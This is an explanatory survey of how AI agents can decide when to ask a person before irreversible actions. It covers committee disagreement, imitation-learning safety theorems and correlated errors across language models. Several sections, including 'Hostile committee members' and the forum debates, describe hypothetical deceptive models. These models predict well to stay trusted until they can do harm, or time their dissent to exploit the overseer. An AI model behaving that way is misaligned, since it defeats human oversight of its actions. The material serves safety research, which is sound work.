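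Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that when a question has several correct answers, a committee's members can be certain of different ones while their average prediction matches the true distribution exactly. High mutual information in the committee therefore doesn't imply that the average prediction is poor, as it does when only one answer is correct. The proof doesn't cover the deletion example, because Tomov and colleagues explicitly set aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve, but it adds a reason not to use mutual information as the trigger for asking. The agent should instead average the members' probabilities for each reading and use those averages to calculate the expected loss.

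When every committee member finds the same two readings equally likely, the voting method also affects whether that ambiguity stays hidden. If each member must name its most likely reading and all of them break the tie the same way, the vote will be unanimous. If each member samples a reading according to its own probabilities, nine members will all give the same one only 0.4% of the time. Repeated sampling is therefore better at revealing this kind of ambiguity than asking each model for its single best interpretation.

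Matsnev's method addresses the same problem without a committee. At each step, a single prompt obtains the model's confidence in its next action and, separately, its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. The agent asks the user when uncertainty about the request crosses a threshold. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. Results were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of incomplete requests the agent caught with the share of its questions that were warranted. On average, the score was 36% higher than with one method that uses a single confidence score and 73% higher than with another.

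All of these methods require the models to detect when a request has more than one reading, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It compared clear questions with versions that lacked the context needed to answer them, using 16 measures of uncertainty and five models. Removing the context lowered the measured uncertainty, which suggests that the models often settled on one reading with apparent confidence.

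### Robots that hand back control

Long before language model agents existed, robotics researchers used disagreement to decide when a machine may act. In imitation learning, a novice controller learns by copying an expert. It needs to practise in unfamiliar situations, but its mistakes there may break the robot. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained several neural networks on the expert's actions and let the novice act only when the networks' average action was close to the expert's and the variance of their actions was below a limit. They called the limit on variance the doubt rule.

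In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum with ten networks, the doubt rule let the novice act only in situations similar to those in its training data. A rule that checked only how far the novice's action was from the expert's also gave the novice control in situations where the two matched by chance, many of them dangerous. In a simulated running task with five networks, the doubt rule trained a better novice with the same loss in the joint performance of novice and expert. Menda and colleagues had no strict definition of safety for the running robot, so they used its score as a stand-in.

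The method treats familiar situations as safe because it assumes that the expert avoids danger. It also assumes that the expert usually has one preferred action in each situation. If an expert steered left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, networks trained to minimise squared error might all predict the average, which is to drive straight into it, with little disagreement. An instruction with two equally likely readings creates the same problem, although an agent's committee can at least report the readings separately.

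EnsembleDAgger also demands a lot of the expert, who must keep acting throughout training, according to *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024). In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) instead consulted the expert only about situations where the networks' predictions varied. On simulated car racing and the running robot, this performed about as well as consulting the expert about every situation, with fewer queries.

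### One model, sampled several times

Diane Lin, who leads development of self-evolving agents at the software company Datadog, described a version of this rule for language models at the AI Engineer World's Fair in *Why Your Agent Disagrees With Itself (And What To Do About It)* (2026). Her team's agent sorts security alerts into harmless and suspicious. The team found the model's confidence scores unreliable, so they ran the same model several times on each alert and sent the alert to a human reviewer when the verdicts differed.

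The right response to many of the disputed alerts depended on what the customer wanted, which the agent could not infer. One customer might want to hear about every password spraying attack, in which an intruder tries a few common passwords on many accounts, while another might want to hear only about attempts that succeed. The reviewer's answer can become a written policy, or the agent can store the case and consult it when a similar alert arrives.

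Lin's team ran 93 alerts three times each. The verdict changed between runs for about 25% of them, and for about 10% once the agent could consult stored cases. These figures measure consistency, but Lin does not report whether the verdicts were correct. If a reviewer's mistake entered the agent's memory, it would make later verdicts consistently wrong and remove the disagreement that might have exposed it. Three runs also miss many unstable cases. If an alert gets the minority verdict one time in five, three independent runs will all agree 52% of the time.

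This use is closer to active learning than to a check before deletion, because each review is meant to improve many later decisions. A wrong verdict can still do damage, but the agent can tolerate some missed disagreements if similar alerts keep arriving, whereas an agent making a single permanent deletion has no later case to learn from.

### Asking before a tool call

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE-Agent, which applies a value-of-information rule to tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. A single model, rather than a committee, proposes several possible commands and marks any settings it cannot determine as unknown. The agent assigns each command a probability based on how many values its unknown settings could take. An unknown setting with four permitted values,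 for example, contributes a factor of one quarter.

The agent then scores each candidate question by how much the answer should raise the probability of its best command, minus a penalty if it has already asked about the same setting. It stops asking when the best score falls below a tenth of the leading command's probability.

To test it, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of 716 tasks involving documents, vehicles, stock trading, travel and files. They created some of the ambiguous requests by removing up to three details from commands that had worked, and a language model played the user who supplied the missing details. With GPT-4o on the ambiguous tasks, the main results were:

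| Method | Tool calls with correct settings | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Agent that also sees the permitted settings | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The reduction in questions is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, since accuracy varied widely between tasks and SAGE-Agent led the stronger alternative by only four percentage points. Even when the request already contained everything it needed, SAGE-Agent asked an average of 1.08 questions per task, most of them probably needless. The alternatives asked about twice as many.

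SAGE-Agent's main weakness for irreversible actions is that its stopping rule uses only the probability of choosing the right command, not the damage a wrong one would do. Suppose it has two candidates with probabilities of 95% and 5%, and one question would settle which is right. Asking would raise the chance of choosing correctly by 0.05, which is less than a tenth of 0.95, so the agent acts without asking. It does this whether the command renames a file or deletes 3,000 accounts. With two candidates, the rule lets the agent act once the leading one is about 91% likely, but deleting the accounts should require 99.9%.

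SAGE-Agent also treats a setting as certain once the model has filled it in. If every command the model proposes defines "old" as a last login more than a year ago, the agent has no unknown setting to ask about, so it deletes the unused accounts.

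## Can asking on disagreement be proved safe?

If every member of a committee interprets "old" the same way, the agent deletes the accounts without asking. Several researchers have looked for conditions under which an agent can trust this agreement. Their proofs concern idealised learners, and nearly all assume that a correct model is available and has enough influence to block a wrong answer.

### One check for 100,000 answers

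Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed an early version of the question as an open problem. Each day, a system predicts how a person would answer 100,000 questions, but the person has time to answer only one. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. The problem is to choose which question the person answers each day so that there are as few bad days as possible, even if the errors follow the most damaging pattern.

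Christiano assumed that an acceptable predictor exists and that the system's total prediction loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 10 bits. Random checks could still allow a million bad days, because finding a single bad prediction among 100,000 by chance takes about 100,000 days, and the system may need to do this ten times. He doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days in the worst case.

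Standard methods reach that figure if the system keeps an explicit set of weighted hypotheses and good ones hold at least a thousandth of the weight. Each day, the person checks the most contested question, the one whose smaller camp has the most weight. Suppose the hypotheses give yes-or-no answers and the system follows the majority. On a bad day, the majority is wrong about some question, so the good hypotheses are in the smaller camp, which must hold at least a thousandth of the original weight. The smaller camp on the most contested question has at least as much weight, so whichever answer the person gives eliminates at least a thousandth of the original weight. This can happen fewer than 1,000 times because the good hypotheses are never eliminated.

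A trained neural network doesn't provide such a set to poll. It gives one prediction per question, and its uncertainty doesn't show whether it has more to learn. Christiano saw no clear way to estimate from its output how far the network falls short of an acceptable predictor, which is what matters here. Several separately trained networks would form an explicit set, but that set might not include a good one.

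Even when this guarantee applies, it is poorly suited to irreversible actions, because it allows almost 1,000 bad days and the daily check doesn't cover the other 99,999 answers. Christiano treated the risk of catastrophe from a few bad predictions as a separate problem to address later.

### Hostile committee members

Searching for the most contested question creates another risk if some members are hostile. A hostile member predicts well enough to stay on the committee until it has a chance to do harm. Some alignment researchers worry that training could select such a model without anyone intending it, since good predictions don't reveal a model's goals.

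A hostile member could disagree about a strange question of its own choosing, and the system would then put that question to the person. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor proposed asking only about questions that arise naturally. The system handles each question before it sees the next:

1. Compare the predictions of the members that have scored well so far.
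2. If they differ significantly, ask the person, use the person's answer, and score every member against it.
3. Otherwise, use the prediction they share.

A hostile member can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't invent one. Taylor argued that this gives it little power, because a question that arises naturally is unlikely to be a bad one to ask.

The scheme is a form of KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or signal that it can't. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* illustrates this with 100 experts. In the simplest case, the experts give definite answers and one of them is always right. The learner ignores any expert that has ever been wrong, answers when the rest are unanimous, and asks otherwise. It never makes a mistake, because the rest always include the reliable expert. Each time it asks, the correct answer rules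 out at least one more expert, so it asks at most 99 times.

This is the rule proposed for agents, and its guarantee is complete in this case. Experts that give probabilities are harder to handle, since one answer rarely proves a probability wrong. According to Arbital, proofs are hard to find for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions would not grow much faster than the number of predictors, but left this unproved.

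### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved results for a much larger class of models. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, a person whose behaviour may be partly random, in a world that never resets. It starts with a finite or countably infinite set of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. At every step it does the following:

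1. Update the weights according to how well each model predicted the demonstrator's past actions.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and ask the demonstrator to act with whatever probability remains.

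If π(a) is the probability that model π assigns to action a, the chance of asking is

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a)

where the minimum runs over the kept models.

Suppose there are three models of what a database administrator would do when told to delete the old customer accounts. Models A, B and C have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Action | A | B | C | Lowest of A and B | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
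| Delete closed accounts | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Delete unused accounts | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Delete previous-system accounts | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | | | | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With α at 0.05, the imitator keeps models A and B. B qualifies because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but C falls short of 0.05 × 1. The imitator deletes the closed accounts 60% of the time, deletes the unused ones 10% of the time, and asks the remaining 30%. It never deletes the previous-system accounts on its own, because A assigns that action zero probability. With α at 0.005, C joins the set and the chance of asking rises to 90%. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious, but it also asks more often.

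The rule's safety comes from taking the minimum. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. Including the times when the imitator asks and the demonstrator chooses the action, the total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. For example, if B is the true model, the closed accounts are removed with probability 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.78, which is 1.3 times 0.60. Since θ is at most 1, no action can become more than twice as likely in one step, so over ten steps a one-in-a-billion accident becomes at most about a one-in-a-million accident.

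Cohen and colleagues tried the imitator on a toy problem about a travel agency. A demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client leaves once the recommendations are 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own.

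Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. That is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run that called for a recommendation. So the rule can work when its assumptions hold. The experiment was designed to meet them, with the true demonstrator among the half-million models and α set very small, at 10⁻¹⁴.

### What the theorems guarantee

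Cohen and colleagues proved five main results, all of which assume that the true demonstrator is in the original set of models:

- The chance of asking shrinks over time, although the questions may never stop entirely.
- The true model stays among the kept ones for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.
- As long as it does, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's.
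- The course of events also stays close to what the demonstrator would have produced. The total divergence may grow, but the average per step tends to zero.
- An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator.

The last two also require that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

The second result shows how to set α. If the true model starts with a weight w of one in a million, keeping it forever with 99% confidence requires an α of one in a hundred million. But nobody knows w in advance, because that would mean knowing how the demonstrator behaves. Cohen and colleagues offered no general method for estimating w.

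The bounds are also far too loose for an agent's developers to use in planning, for example to choose a committee size. If all the models in the travel agency start with equal weight, the bound on questions comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which a learner that asked at every step would easily satisfy. The bound on unlikely events is just as weak. In a favourable case with two actions, a prior weight of a tenth on the truth, and α at 0.001, the theorem implies nothing even for a single step unless the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below roughly 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰. A run in this example would have to last more than a trillion steps before the theorem covered events that the simple doubling argument misses. The theorems do establish that safe imitation is possible in the long run.

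The imitator also misses ambiguity when every model assigns 50/50 odds. If all the kept models correctly predict that the user will delete the closed accounts half the time and the unused accounts the other half, the two minima add up to 1 and the imitator never asks. The theorems cover only demonstrators whose actions depend on the recorded history and chance, so they don't account for what the user privately means by "old" on this occasion. The imitator would match the user's long-run frequencies perfectly and still delete the wrong accounts about half the time.

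An agent therefore still needs the expected-loss rule for such cases. The imitator's rule could also help check whether the models' probabilities are reliable.

### When no rule can be enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked what an agent can achieve when some mistakes are irreparable. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. Its regret is the difference between two products:

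regret = Π (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step) − Π (agent's chance at each step)

A regret of 1 means that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent certainly does not.

Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption lets the agent learn from the mentor. Even so, they proved that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero has regret that approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. In that case, the agent is almost certain to meet a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided.

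The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent has asked about 1,000 of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and will be wrong on about 450,000 steps. With the steepest payoffs the example allows, each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the risks accumulate, and the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000. No rule for spotting disagreement would help, since the answers the agent has received are consistent with every possible pattern of correct actions in the remaining sections.

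Safety guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn, which roughly means that the class isn't flexible enough to fit every pattern of correct actions. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both tend to zero. So the impossibility result doesn't rule out safe agents in general, but a guarantee has to assume something about how the mentor's choices in different situations are related.

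### Asking because a situation is unfamiliar

That algorithm keeps weights on candidate policies and picks one to propose an action. It then finds the most similar earlier input on which the mentor took that action. If the two inputs differ too much, it asks the mentor, whether or not the policies disagree. It also asks at random from time to time, which keeps the weights accurate.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to agents that must also do useful work in a world where their actions change what happens next. They proved that an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor, on average, while asking less and less often. The result holds even though the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and can never reset it.

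An unfamiliarity trigger can make the agent ask even when the committee does not disagree. If the agent has never permanently deleted anything for this company, it asks first, even if every available model interprets "old" as unused for a year. Random checks can also expose a mistake that all the models share, as in the high-low game.

However, the trigger depends entirely on how the agent measures similarity. The 2025 paper discusses spots on an X-ray, where a 3.1 mm spot usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3 mm one. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, though, the measure must treat the two as very different. The problem is worse with language, because two managers may send identical requests to delete old accounts when one means closed accounts and the other means unused ones. A measure that compares only the wording would put the distance between the requests at zero, and the agent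 would apply the first manager's answer to the second manager's request.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to measure distances between situations, which they compare to perfectly detecting unfamiliar inputs, something nobody can yet do. The number of questions is also an obstacle, because it grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions in one dimension but 534,000 in ten, and a realistic description of a user's request would probably need many more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded examples so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation from scratch.

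### Is the right model in the set?

All of these guarantees require something correct to be present from the start. Christiano needs a thousandth of the hypotheses to be correct, Taylor needs one good predictor, Cohen and colleagues need the true demonstrator, and Plaut and colleagues need the mentor's policy. This is the realisability assumption from active learning, and the proofs depend mainly on it.

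Without it, the imitator can fail just as the single-threshold committee did above 0.9. If every kept model gives the unused accounts 99% and the closed ones 1%, the imitator never asks, even if the user would delete the previous-system accounts.

Having the true model in the original set isn't enough either. If its weight is 1 in 10,000 and α is 0.001, the imitator drops it at the start. If the remaining models agree with one another, the imitator never asks, so it never gets the evidence that would bring the true model back. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act for a while first, so that the true model gains weight before the imitator takes over. If half the models, by weight, confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight roughly doubles each time and rises from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty in 13 or 14 steps. In the worst case, though,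 each step eliminates only one model.

A committee of nine language models has no long list of unlikely candidates, so no choice of α can restore a reading that is missing from all nine. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realisability is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model will always differ somewhat from the person it represents. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough to keep bad events unlikely, but they didn't prove it.

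In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that even a harmless model that is a good approximation may not stay on the committee. It must never fall far behind the hostile models, yet no realistic model covers everything. In the discussion that followed, he imagined models of a woman named Sally. One harmless model includes her opinions about flowers, and a hostile one includes her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in her life, the harmless model loses weight and may drop out. The remaining hostile models could then agree on something disastrous.

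Cohen replied that luck should affect both kinds of model equally, so there ought to be a harmless model that has the same information about butter. He added that his theorem bounds the chance of ever losing the true model, so the risk doesn't build up with every step. But the theorem assumes realisability. Demski noted that without this assumption, the leading models can keep changing places indefinitely, and there is no particular reason to expect a harmless one to stay near the top.

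### How many questions would hostile models cause?

Cohen had announced an early version of the imitator in a February 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the worry that training may produce a model with goals of its own. Christiano opened the discussion with a case in which hostile models greatly increase the resources the rule needs.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, one of them correct, and 1,000 risky decisions. On one decision, which the agent can't identify in advance, the 999 bad models all recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the other decisions, a single bad model raises a false alarm and the other models are right. The agent sees a vote of 999 to 1 every time. It can't tell a false alarm from the one dissent that matters, so it has to ask about all 1,000 decisions.

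In this example, the number of questions is the inverse of the correct model's prior weight. Christiano thought that weight was probably below one in 2 to the power of 100 trillion for a full model of a human. Cohen agreed that the example was valid but considered it unrealistic. Early on, each answer should eliminate a large share of the wrong models, so the number of questions should depend mainly on the weight of hostile models relative to the correct one.

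Cohen and Christiano disagreed about that ratio. Cohen expected hostile models to be more complicated, and so to start with less weight, because each must compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so a model that reaches the right answer by reasoning may be simpler than a direct description of that answer. If the hostile models were 100 bits shorter, there could be about 2¹⁰⁰ of them for every correct one.

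Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that makes this dependence explicit. Suppose hostile models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the correct model has at least δ. The agent discards every model below δ and acts only if one answer leads the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model supports the other answer. Hostile models can't create such a lead by themselves. For yes-or-no decisions and a person who always answers consistently, the number of questions is roughly

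log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

While the remaining models carry a lot of weight, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one model, and only about ε/δ models are left. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and δ is 1 in a million, the agent asks about 113 questions. If the hostile models outweigh the correct one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, the formula gives far too many questions to be practical.

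Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the number of questions for this simple case, but he still thought the ratio had a significant chance of being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also asked whether it was safe for an agent to wait for an answer, because many well-behaved systems might stop at the same moment.

Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew the objection after others explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could still select a hostile model. He continued to think most of the danger lay in the ways real training differs from ideal Bayesian updating.

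### Can the demonstrator always answer?

Demski thought the most serious flaw was that hostile models could decide when the system asks. A hostile model in a self-driving car could force a question just as the car needs to swerve. More generally, a sufficiently capable model might exploit the effects that a question's timing has on the world. Taylor had raised a milder version of the problem and suggested predicting which questions would come up, so that the system could ask about contested ones early. She wanted the search for them to be weak, because a powerful search would again let hostile models steer what the person sees.

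Cohen considered the danger small. A hostile model can force a question only by making a wrong prediction, and it then loses its place, so it gets one chance. Its choice of moment conveys little information, since picking one step out of a million carries about 20 bits. In the car example, the driver could get a few seconds' warning before taking control. Demski wasn't persuaded, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent hostile model could exploit any channel it controlled.

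An agent about to delete customer accounts needs a quick answer less than a car does, because the deletion can usually wait until morning, as long as somebody eventually replies. Demski pointed out that the system might need human feedback at any point in the future, since it may take an extremely long time to settle on the correct model. Cohen considered this a small burden because one person could answer questions from many copies of the system.

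### The cost of running many models

Demski also objected that a committee of 100 models takes about 100 times as much computation as a single model. Cohen replied that an ideal learner has to consider many hypotheses before it can find the best one, so keeping the next-best ones adds little computation. Demski pointed out that deep learning instead adjusts one model step by step and never holds a list of alternatives, so a committee of neural networks requires a separate training run for each member. An agent's developers can avoid the extra training by using models that already exist.

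More models help only if they fail independently. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a model that would object to a dangerous mistake. With independent runs, ten models give a 65% chance of at least one objection, and 29 give 95%. If the runs all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many models there are. Demski expected something close to this second case, because whatever makes a training method unsafe is likely to affect every model it produces.

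## Why would separately built models make the same mistake?

An agent's developers could build a committee from models that different companies trained separately. If each model made its own kind of mistake, the members would rarely all misread "old" in the same way. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim, and shows that its frequency depends on each model's error rate and how strongly their errors are correlated. Several studies have found that language models from different companies give the same wrong answers far more often than chance would produce, though the reasons are less clear.

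### Spread and shared bias

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out how disagreement is related to error when committee members predict numbers. If the committee's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

where disagreement is the members' average squared distance from their own average. To derive this, split each member's error into two parts: the distance from the truth to the committee's average, and the distance from that average to the member. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which vanishes when added up over the members because their distances from their own average cancel out.

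Suppose three members predict 4, 5 and 6. Their average is 5, and their disagreement is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

| Truth | Average squared error of the members | Disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 9 | 16 2/3 | 2/3 | 16 |

The disagreement is the same in both rows because it is calculated without the true answer. It measures how far apart the members' answers are, so it can't reveal a bias they all share. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows this by averaging the formula over the members' random variation. The square of the shared bias then appears as a separate term, which the members' diversity does not reduce.

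The same is true of probabilities. If three models assign probabilities of 85%, 90% and 95% to "old" meaning unused, their disagreement, measured as variance, is about 0.002. The squared error of their average is 0.01 if the user meant the unused accounts and 0.81 if the user did not.

The formula does support asking when members disagree. The committee's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. A large disagreement therefore proves that some members are badly wrong, but members that agree may also be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out both facts when they extended query by committee to numerical predictions. They also noted that the members of a strongly biased committee compute very similar functions, so the members agree even on inputs unlike their training data.

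### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They counted only joint mistakes because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Two of their datasets came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the same résumé-job pairs themselves and measured the correlation between the models' deviations from those human ratings.

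| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items | 12,032 questions | 14,042 questions | 1,800 pairs, 450 rated by hand |
| Expected if errors were unrelated | 12.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Observed | 42.3% | 60% | about 0.65 |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not available | not available |
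| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant. On the Hugging Face data, models of similar size also shared more wrong answers, but being large made almost no difference once the regression accounted for accuracy.

The accuracy figures matter most to an agent's developers, who would probably choose the strongest models available. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. For two models of average accuracy from the same company, it predicts 62%. These are associations, so they don't show that raising a model's accuracy would itself cause it to share more mistakes with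 other models.

### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models with a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is the figure for two unrelated models that are equally accurate and spread their wrong answers evenly. If they give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has k options, then

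expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models would. Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 65% and CAPA is 0.42. If each is right only half the time, the expected agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.70, because far less of their agreement comes from both being right.

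Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, in all 14 subjects of one set and most tasks in the other. This agrees with the regression by Kim and colleagues, but the two studies used the same leaderboard and many of the same questions, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Their models are also well behind current ones, and the trend may not have continued.

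### Errors in forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and averaged 0.77.

Spiro warns that the models may have been trained on some of the outcomes, because the questions were settled between 2019 and 2025. On 27.1% of the questions, all three models were both correct and extremely confident, which suggests leakage. Removing those questions raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.78. Obvious leakage therefore doesn't explain the correlation, although this filter would miss a leak that affected only one or two models.

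A bigger problem is that Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the questions resolve to "yes", and forecasters choose probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts adds 0.0625, so any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.3125, or 0.80. A correlation near 0.8 can therefore arise without any shared bias. Spiro compares the models' correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 found among human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if that research measured errors on similar yes-or-no questions. The résumé correlation has a milder form of this problem, because any noise in a human rating enters every model's error.

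The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points.

### Where a shared bias could come from

Researchers have proposed several sources of shared mistakes: overlapping training text from the web, common base models, similar preference training, similar architecture, and convergence as models improve. Overlapping training text has the strongest experimental support. Most of the evidence for the others is correlational.

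Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign 50% of the probability to the correct solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, models with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%. When the wrong solutions followed a single consistent rule for each type of problem, they assigned it 49%. Both figures are averages over four training runs, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The models therefore partly filtered out random errors, but none of the separately trained models filtered out the consistent ones.

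This evidence is causal because Krestnikov changed the structure of the errors while keeping their frequency and format the same. It is less clear how far the result applies to larger models and ordinary language. In another of his experiments, models gave a correct solution somewhat more weight than one produced by a consistent false rule, and he could not explain the difference. But if most writing about "old accounts" refers to inactive ones, training would plausibly give every model that association, which would be a mistake only when a user meant something else.

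Studies of existing models are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from competing companies about 300 writing systems. The models over- and underestimated how common particular features were in much the same way, which the study attributes to shared web text. In Spiro's study, the models' bias varied by topic much as human forecasters' bias had before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics and again subtracts many of the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts.

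Models can also share mistakes because they derive from the same earlier model. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was probably built from a close relative of the other, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A common base model, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or an error in the leaderboard's records could explain such a match. The "same architecture" result in the regression may also partly reflect shared origins, because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are modified versions of others.

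Preference training and instruction tuning teach a model to give the kinds of answers people want. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, and suggested that developers may use similar instruction data. They also compared a few models before and after tuning. One of these, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture from the transformers that underlie most language models. Their CAPA scores were:

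| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Every pair became more similar after tuning. Comparing models before and after gives somewhat better evidence that tuning was the cause than comparing unrelated models, but the companies may have changed several things at once. CAPA also tends to be lower when models spread their probability over many options, even if they favour the same ones. If tuning made the models more confident, their CAPA scores could have risen for that reason alone.

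Architecture seems to matter less than training. Among the base models, the two Falcon models, only one of which is a transformer, resembled each other more than the Falcon transformer resembled Llama or Mistral, which are also transformers. But this pattern reversed after tuning, and the comparison includes only one model family with a non-transformer architecture.

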